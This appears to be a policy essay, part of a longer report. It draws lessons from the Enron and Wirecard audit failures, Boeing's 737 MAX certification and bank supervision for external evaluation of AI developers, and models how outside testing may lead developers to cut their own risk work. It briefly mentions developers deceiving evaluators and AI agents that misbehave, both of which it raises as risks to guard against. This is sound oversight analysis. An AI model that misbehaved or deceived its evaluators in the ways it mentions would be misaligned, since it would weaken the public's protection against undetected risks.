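Short sellers borrow shares, sell them, and profit if they can buy them back for less. Some had bet against Wirecard because they believed the allegations, but BaFin treated their bets as a possible attack on an honest company. According to evidence before the parliamentary inquiry, BaFin imposed the ban partly because prosecutors in Munich had passed on a claim from Wirecard's side that an attack was planned. The prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

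Wirecard hired the audit firm KPMG in October 2019 to investigate the allegations. KPMG confirmed that two of Wirecard's partners had made payments totalling €85 million. To verify a balance of €1 billion, it asked for the trustees' bank statements, which Wirecard couldn't produce. In March 2020, Wirecard announced that KPMG had so far found no sign of manipulation. It made a similar claim when the report came out in April, although KPMG could not confirm that the €1 billion existed without the bank statements.

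By June, EY had learned that the confirmations for €1.9 billion were false and had told BaFin. BaFin notified prosecutors on June 18, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. Outside checks eventually exposed the fraud, but only after auditors insisted on evidence they could have asked for years earlier.

### Why one failure became many

Checks that looked separate mostly relied on an earlier check. At Enron, the rating agencies and the SEC relied on Andersen's audit, and at Wirecard, BaFin relied on FREP, which waited for KPMG. When one check missed a problem, the checks that relied on it were almost certain to miss it too, even if their methods were different.

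The companies also supplied or commissioned much of the evidence. In early 2019, for example, a Singapore law firm examined the alleged forgeries for Wirecard. Wirecard then announced accounting errors affecting 2017 turnover by only €1.5 million, out of about €1.5 billion. Even if the investigation into a few Asian subsidiaries was accurate, it couldn't show that the much larger revenue from the partners was real.

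Some of the people meant to scrutinize these companies had a financial reason to be lenient. When the scandal broke, all 15 analysts at major Wall Street firms who covered Enron were recommending its shares, and ten still were three weeks later. Their employers wanted Enron's investment banking business.

National pride may have helped Wirecard. It was a rare German technology success and joined the country's main share index in 2018. On a visit to China in September 2019, Chancellor Angela Merkel raised the company's plans to expand. She told the inquiry that she had no reason at the time to suspect serious irregularities. BaFin reported to the finance ministry about the case so often and in such detail that ESMA saw a heightened risk of political influence, though it found no concrete evidence of any. Some BaFin employees who gathered market intelligence had traded Wirecard securities.

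But bias doesn't explain every failure. ESMA found that FREP was independent of the government, Wirecard and EY, and that it had enough skilled staff. FREP still didn't look hard enough at the riskiest parts of Wirecard's business or at the allegations against the company. Since FREP already had independence and funding, reforms that aim only at those two things may not prevent this kind of failure.

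The division of work between the German authorities made things worse. BaFin could take over an examination from FREP only if it had substantial doubts about it, but FREP told BaFin too little for it to form any. Both bodies had to report suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they thought they needed strong grounds first and may have lacked the powers to gather them. The body that oversees auditors wasn't allowed to tell BaFin or FREP when it found that an auditor had broken the rules. Even inside BaFin, one team received a complaint that should have raised doubts about Wirecard's accounts and didn't pass it to the team responsible for accounts.

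People with no formal role often saw more than the auditors and supervisors did. A large US pension investor avoided Enron in its actively managed funds as early as 1998 because Enron kept so many entities off its balance sheet. In May 2001, the research firm Off Wall Street called Enron a bad investment. Both could judge Enron without its permission, and both cared about being right because their own or their clients' money depended on it.

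ESMA had a small part in the events it reviewed, since it had approved BaFin's 2019 short-selling ban, which its review didn't cover. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, complained that ESMA hadn't looked into how BaFin handled the Financial Times' warnings. This is only partly fair, because ESMA criticized both bodies it reviewed for neglecting press reports when choosing which accounts to examine. The German politician Sven Giegold (2020), in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*, also objected that the review's framework was narrow.

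Enron and Wirecard are famous because the checks failed. Nobody knows how many frauds similar checks have stopped or discouraged, so the two cases can show how a failure spreads from one check to the next, but not how often this happens.

### Did the reforms work?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, signed in July 2002, was a direct response to Enron's collapse and WorldCom's even larger bankruptcy that summer. It makes auditors report to the audit committee, limits what else they can sell to their clients, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to someone else every five years.

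Before the Act, private professional groups did most of the work of regulating auditors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. The Act gave that job to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC supervises. CBS News' *Wall Street Watchdogs Get An 'F'* reports that the accounting industry opposed one candidate to lead the board, the pension fund director John Biggs. A divided SEC chose William Webster instead in October 2002, and within weeks he was about to resign, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

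The Act also requires the SEC to review every listed company's reports at least once every three years. This requirement would have made little difference at Enron, which went bankrupt less than three years after its last review.

The best evidence that PCAOB inspections help comes from foreign companies with shares listed in the US, because some countries let the board inspect their auditors and others refused. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in financial controls, than auditors who were not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries may have differed in other ways, but this is better evidence than a comparison of the number of scandals before and after the Act.

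Even so, audits are far from reliable. In 46% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the average audit is probably better than this. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019 after some of its staff cheated by using stolen information about which audits the board would inspect. Secret AI safety tests could leak in the same way.

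In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business. Its collapse left four large audit firms. AI has so few expert evaluators that regulators might hesitate to punish a bad one severely, for fear of losing it.

Germany's reform, the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021, abolished the two-stage system, and since 2022 BaFin has examined companies' accounts itself. It can demand information from auditors and other outsiders, and can search premises with a court's permission. Companies must change audit firms at least every ten years, and auditors face higher liability for mistakes. The law also restricts trading by BaFin's staff.

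BaFin's new power to investigate is probably the strongest part of the reform, because BaFin no longer has to doubt an examination it cannot see before it can step in. The ten-year limit on an auditor's tenure would have helped less, since EY had audited Wirecard for only about ten years when the fraud came out.

It is too early to tell whether the German law prevents fraud. If a fraud on Wirecard's scale comes to light once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing none in five years even if the law did nothing. AI regulators will face a worse version of this problem, because a law meant to prevent rare catastrophes can look successful for decades whether or not it works.

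### Which lessons carry over to AI?

EY could have asked the bank whether Wirecard's account contained €1.9 billion. No one can give an evaluator a similarly definite answer about whether a new AI model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack. Executives at both Enron and Wirecard also knew the truth and hid it, whereas an AI developer may sincerely believe a risk estimate that turns out to be badly wrong.

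But AI reviews also depend on facts that someone can check, such as whether staff ran a required test, or whether the tested model is the one customers use. Anthropic got one such fact wrong in its February report, when it missed the inactive classifiers on contractors' platforms. To catch honest mistakes as well as lies, an evaluator should get records directly from the system that produced them, much as auditors should have done with the escrow accounts, instead of accepting a summary from the people whose work the records describe.

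Enron's accounts also relied on predictions. In 1991, the company asked the SEC to let its gas trading business use "mark-to-market" accounting, which meant recording the expected profits of a whole contract on the day it was signed, even if the contract would last many years. Enron assured the SEC that its figures wouldn't depend much on subjective judgments, and attached supporting letters from Andersen and another audit firm. In January 1992, the SEC said it wouldn't object. Enron then started using the method a year earlier than the SEC had agreed, and the SEC apparently never responded. The SEC had no procedure for checking how the method worked in practice.

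An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by approving a developer's method of estimating risk and then never checking the results. It could instead ask the developer for predictions that can be checked later. For example, if a developer predicts that its classifier will stop 99% of a certain kind of attack, the regulator can compare that figure with what happens in the six months after release. A developer that repeatedly underestimates risk in these predictions deserves less trust on estimates that nobody can check. This is more than the SEC did, though it won't directly test an estimate about a rare catastrophe.

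The lesson about copied approvals also applies to AI, and probably matters more there. An accountant who doubts another's figures can often count the money again, but redoing a judgment about a model may take months and rare expertise, so reviewers will be tempted to cite the earlier judgment instead. Each reviewer should therefore say which facts it checked itself, which it accepted from the developer, and which it took from another reviewer, so that a board doesn't mistake repeated citations of one test for separate tests.

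Harsher punishment carries over less well to AI. It can deter an executive from inventing a bank balance, but it can't prevent an honest mistake about what a model can do. Suspicion of management doesn't help much either if the evaluator shares management's mistaken belief. But developers could also deceive their evaluators, and an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit would be a poor defense against a developer that behaved like Wirecard.

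AI also has no close equivalent of the short seller. Even if a developer's shares are publicly traded, short sellers profit from exposing dangers to the share price, which may not be the dangers that matter most to the public. AI regulators will have to rely more on journalists, independent researchers and employees who come forward. FREP said it couldn't legally talk to the whistle-blower who wrote to it, and ESMA recommended changing the law if that was true. ESMA also wanted FREP to record its reasons whenever it decided a press report wasn't relevant. A government AI institute could do the same whenever it decides a serious outside warning isn't relevant, and have someone who didn't work on the original test review the reasons.

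## Does outside testing weaken a developer's own responsibility for risk?

Germany's state supervisor relied on a private panel to check Wirecard's accounts, and the panel waited for KPMG. An AI developer could similarly come to rely on an outside evaluator and search less carefully for dangers itself. This could happen without laziness or dishonesty, because the developer may decide that its own search is no longer worth the effort if an outsider will probably catch a flaw anyway.

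### When extra work stops paying

Suppose a dangerous flaw costs a developer 100 if it reaches the public. The developer's ordinary tests find half of such flaws, and extra work costing 20 would raise that share to 80%. If nobody else tests the model, the extra work is worth doing, because it lowers the developer's expected loss from 50 to 20, which saves more than the work costs.

Now suppose an external evaluator catches 60% of whatever the developer misses. The extra work cuts the share of flaws that get past the developer from 50% to 20%, and the share that get past both from 20% to 8%. It now saves the developer only 12, so a developer that considers only its own costs will skip it. Then 20% of flaws reach the public, the same share as when the developer did the extra work without an evaluator, so the evaluator has saved the developer money but has not made the public safer.

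The outcome is different if the developer also loses money on flaws that the evaluator catches, for instance through a delayed launch. If each of these flaws costs the developer 50, a flaw that the developer misses costs it 70 on average (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50). The extra work then saves 21, just enough to justify it, and only 8% of flaws reach the public. Any cost above about 44 per flaw caught by the evaluator would have the same effect.

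| Evaluator | What the extra work saves the developer | Worth doing for 20? | Flaws that reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Yes | 20% |
| Catches 30% of what remains | 21 | Yes | 14% |
| Catches 40% | 18 | No | 30% |
| Catches 60% | 12 | No | 20% |
| Catches 90% | 3 | No | 5% |
| Catches 60%, and each catch costs the developer 50 | 21 | Yes | 8% |

A mediocre evaluator can therefore be worse than none. One that catches 40% of problems is just reliable enough that the developer stops the extra work, but it misses too many to replace that work.

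These results depend on the extra work being only narrowly worth doing. If the work cost 10, the developer would do it in every case in the table except the one where the evaluator catches 90%. If a flaw that reached the public cost the developer 200, the extra work would be worth doing even with an evaluator who caught 60% and cost the developer nothing.

The developer also has to know how good the evaluator is. If it expects the evaluator to catch 60% and the true figure is 20%, it will skip the extra work, and 40% of flaws will reach the public.

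An outside evaluator is also less likely to make a developer cut back its own testing if the two use different methods, and it will find more of what the developer misses. For example, a developer's ordinary tests might find 50 out of 100 flaws, and extra work might find 30 more, leaving 20 that its methods can't detect. If the evaluator finds the same 30 flaws as the extra work, that work adds nothing. If the evaluator finds the other 20 instead, the developer still has 30 flaws to gain from the extra work, and doing it means that all 100 are found.

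### More guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US began deploying more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. A new guard might be working with terrorists. Guards might also leave the work to each other, which Sagan calls social shirking, and managers who felt better protected might take more risks.

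Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much the results of Sagan's model of shirking depend on its assumed numbers. In that model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two of them stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56%, and six stop none. Bunn tried a version in which each additional guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. By the same calculation, five guards then stop about 92% of attacks. With a multiplier of 0.95, a large enough force stops nearly all attacks.

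Bunn found no public data showing which version is more accurate. A later computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can't measure how much real guards shirk. Even under Sagan's pessimistic numbers, two guards are better than one. If those numbers applied to AI, a first outside evaluator would still help, and the trouble would begin with the third or fourth check.

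Adding guards could also make each one braver. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some US plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be outgunned. Guards in a larger force might stay and fight. Similarly, a small risk team at an AI developer may be more willing to challenge an executive if it expects an outside evaluator to raise the same problem.

### Banks under closer watch

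Research on bank supervision has better data. Each of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks supervises the banking groups in its own district and pays more attention to the largest ones. A group that ranks near the top in one district might rank much lower in another. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the New York Fed, the top five in a district get 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than groups of similar size outside the top five.

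*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compared top-ranked banking groups, which got more supervisory attention, with groups in other districts that were similar in size, market share, complexity and other features. The top-ranked groups had about 15–25% fewer bad loans relative to their lending, and steadier earnings. Their profits were no lower, and their growth wasn't significantly slower. The estimates suggest that 20% more supervisory hours are associated with 9–10% less volatile earnings.

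If banks had cut back their own efforts by as much as supervisors added, their risk wouldn't have fallen. The study can't rule out a smaller cutback, because the researchers measured the banks' overall risk and not how hard their risk staff worked. It also doesn't show how supervision lowered risk. Hirtle and colleagues think that closer supervision may give risk managers more influence, and that supervisors' requests for information may push banks to build better data systems. Both would strengthen the bank's internal lines of defense.

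Other studies have similar findings. Hirtle and colleagues cite research suggesting that banks took more risk and earned less after supervisors closed a nearby office. If those banks had only been leaving risk management to supervisors, they could have resumed it themselves. Delis and colleagues found that banks' risk fell after public enforcement actions, according to Liberty Street Economics.

The comparison isn't a randomized trial, and the top-ranked banks could differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't observe. The supervisors can also fine a bank or restrict its growth, so a flaw they find is expensive for the bank. This resembles the last row of the table above. Most AI evaluators have no comparable power.

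A bank's owners might respond to regulation differently from its managers. Bisetti (2023) notes that, in theory, regulation can reduce what shareholders spend on monitoring managers. This is a kind of substitution, but it does no harm if the regulator monitors the managers at least as well as the shareholders would have.

### Ratings that replaced a second look

Before 2008, many buyers of securities backed by US mortgages relied on credit ratings instead of doing their own analysis. In a 2009 working paper, the economist Manuel Adelino tested whether the initial yields on mortgage securities issued from 2003 to 2007 predicted later downgrades and defaults. For securities rated below AAA they did, even after he took the rating into account, so the buyers seem to have known something beyond the rating. For AAA securities, the yields did not predict downgrades or defaults.

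Buyers of AAA-rated mortgage securities either didn't check them for problems or checked and found none. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

Outside assessments can replace a firm's own risk analysis even inside its second line of defense, as happened at the Swiss bank UBS. In a 2008 report to its shareholders, UBS admitted that its market risk staff had relied on the AAA ratings of some subprime positions. It said a full analysis might have shown that the positions wouldn't necessarily perform as their ratings implied. UBS had the staff to do such an analysis itself.

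Financial rules encouraged this reliance, because banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and some investors could buy nothing else. The rules did not reward a buyer for doing its own research and concluding that a AAA security was risky. An AI law that treated one evaluator's favorable report as sufficient would give developers a similar reason not to investigate further.

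Research on company audits mostly covers the reverse case, in which outside auditors rely on the company's staff. In 2001, Felix, Gramling and Maletta reported that external auditors of large US companies charged lower fees where internal auditors contributed more to the audit, which suggests that the external auditors did less of the work. That doesn't necessarily weaken an audit. A 2011 study of 214 companies by Lin, Pizzini and colleagues found that companies whose internal and external auditors coordinated more also disclosed serious weaknesses in their controls more often. Working together may have helped the auditors find more weaknesses, or companies with bad controls may have needed more coordination.

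### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work on its behalf. This means the agency doesn't have to hire as many engineers as the companies it regulates, and flying became very safe under the arrangement. Delegating the work also makes the agency depend on what those employees tell it.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Two MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

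Investigators for a US House committee found that Boeing had known for years that a pilot might react too slowly if MCAS activated wrongly. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react, and Boeing judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the result but didn't pass it on. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in these roles reported undue pressure.

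After the crashes, Boeing defended itself by saying that the FAA had certified the MAX under the same requirements and processes as earlier planes, but the FAA had relied on Boeing's judgment when certifying it. Something similar could happen in AI if an evaluator accepts a developer's assurances about its internal tests and the developer then presents the evaluator's report as independent confirmation.

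In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with their work. This should help protect those employees from pressure, but it does less to help an agency that lacks the expertise to question what they report.

### Signs at AI developers

There seems to be no controlled study of whether outside testing makes AI developers try less hard. The available evidence comes from individual cases, which point in both directions.

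People have at least read too much into outside tests. In a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its early work on them was informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. METR's team, then part of another organization, never tested the final version of GPT-4, which was better at some relevant tasks than the versions it tested.

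AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, although many people concerned with AI safety believed it had a standing arrangement to test models before release. Anyone who expected METR to raise the alarm had less reason to ask what the companies were doing themselves.

METR now has much more access, and it lists pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. This makes the old misunderstanding less likely, but it also makes METR's name more useful to a developer that wants to reassure customers. In May, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but rejected Anthropic's evidence for that conclusion. A developer could accurately quote only the agreement, but readers would probably take it for an endorsement of the company's risk work.

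There is no well-documented case of a developer dropping an internal test because an outsider would run it. This is only slightly reassuring, since a company would have little reason to announce such a decision, and the staff who planned the test might not know why it lost its funding.

Anthropic has revised risk reports after METR's criticism, and OpenAI has fixed flaws that CAISI and UK AISI found. METR also advised Anthropic in 2025 to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' written reasoning, and reports that Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. It is harder to find examples of a developer expanding its own risk staff or giving them more authority after outside criticism.

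A revised report doesn't by itself show whether the developer learned from the reviewer or sent a rough draft because it expected the reviewer to find the mistakes. The faults in first drafts could help distinguish the two. If the developer is learning, its first drafts should improve each year, and if it is relying on the reviewer, they should stay the same or get worse. METR (2026) made this easier to check by writing separate reviews of Anthropic's original sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and of a revised version three weeks later.

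A developer could also run an experiment in which it plants ten known flaws in each of 40 systems, assigns a separate internal team to each system, and tells a random half of the teams that an outside evaluator will test after them. If those teams slackened as much as in the earlier example, they would find about 100 of their 200 flaws, while the other teams would find about 160 of theirs. But teams that know they are in an experiment may try harder than usual. Bunn sees the same problem with mock attacks on nuclear plants, where guards know when the test will happen.

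### Keeping the risk with the developer

The simplest safeguard is for the developer to write down its own case for releasing a model before it hears any outside opinion. Bowman and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2025 as practice for possible future obligations. In its review, METR advised the company to identify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong, and to make more predictions of how models would perform. A developer that has already committed itself on these points can't simply adopt the evaluator's reasoning later and present it as its own.

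METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers to METR's checklist of assumptions. An engineer who knew an answer was wrong could then object, which an outsider with little access couldn't do.

An evaluator who reads the developer's case first may examine only the issues that case raises. METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review soon after it received the report, so it could also have come to overlook the same things the internal reviewers did. An evaluator could reduce this problem by listing its own main concerns before reading either document.

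A second safeguard is to have a named executive sign the case. Ownership of risks is often vague. *Three lines of defence* (Turner, 2022) cites a survey of 113 compliance, risk and audit executives. In it, 61% were only "somewhat confident" that their organizations could assign each risk and control to a specific person or role, and another 15% weren't confident at all. For the model that may help people make pathogens, one executive would have to state that the staff had tested the classifier against long, persistent attacks and that the remaining risk was acceptable.

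Personal accountability can also lead executives to focus on audit results instead of risk. Turner writes that after the UK made senior managers in finance more accountable and changed how firms paid their staff, those managers prioritized getting clean audit reports. Firms often judged them by the number of audit findings rather than by how well they handled risk. An AI executive in that position might steer the evaluator towards easy questions. The signed statement should therefore describe the danger and the company's own tests, and should not rest solely on a favorable outside report.

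A signature also does little to hold an executive responsible without enforcement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under that part of the Act, and a jury acquitted him even though the company had committed a huge accounting fraud.

Developers could also have outsiders review the case but not approve the release. Turner reports that a common argument against counting outsiders as a fourth line is that a firm shouldn't need regulators to keep it within the risk it has chosen to accept. The same choice comes up after accidents, where METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it. If outsiders only review it, the developer's staff have to work out for themselves why their agents misbehaved. The staff may learn less when outsiders lead,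 but they also have fewer chances to avoid embarrassing questions.

A developer can ignore a reviewer that has no power to block a release. Giving a public authority that power would solve this, and it needn't shift responsibility away from the company, provided that approval isn't a legal defense. In 2009, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a drug's warning label didn't protect the manufacturer from a lawsuit claiming that the warning was inadequate. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, it had ruled that federal approval did block many such claims against makers of certain medical devices. The drug rule would give AI developers more reason to keep looking for dangers.

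The earlier arithmetic also supports penalizing the developer for dangers that outsiders find. The penalty could be a delayed release, a smaller bonus for the responsible executive, or a public report of the failure. Developers might respond by hiding things from evaluators or choosing weak ones. In the example, a company shouldn't want to do this as long as the penalty for a caught flaw is less than the 100 it loses when a flaw reaches the public. It still benefits from a good evaluator if the penalty is 50, but at 150 it would be better off if the evaluator found nothing.

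An individual manager may see it differently, because the penalty comes this quarter, while the disaster may come after the manager has left or not at all. A smaller penalty for flaws that the developer reports before the evaluator finds them would give managers more reason to be honest. Evaluators might also soften their findings if they knew that each one would cost someone a bonus, so someone other than the evaluators should set the penalty.

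Random testing could preserve the developer's effort without any penalty. Suppose the evaluator that catches 60% tests only half of a developer's models, chosen at random after the developer has finished its own tests. On average, the evaluator then catches 30% of what the developer misses. The extra work saves the developer 21 and is again worth doing, so only 14% of flaws reach the public, compared with 20% if the evaluator tests every model. But this would leave half the models without an outside test. If one of those caused a catastrophe, few people would accept the lower average as an excuse, so random testing suits routine updates better than the most capable new models.
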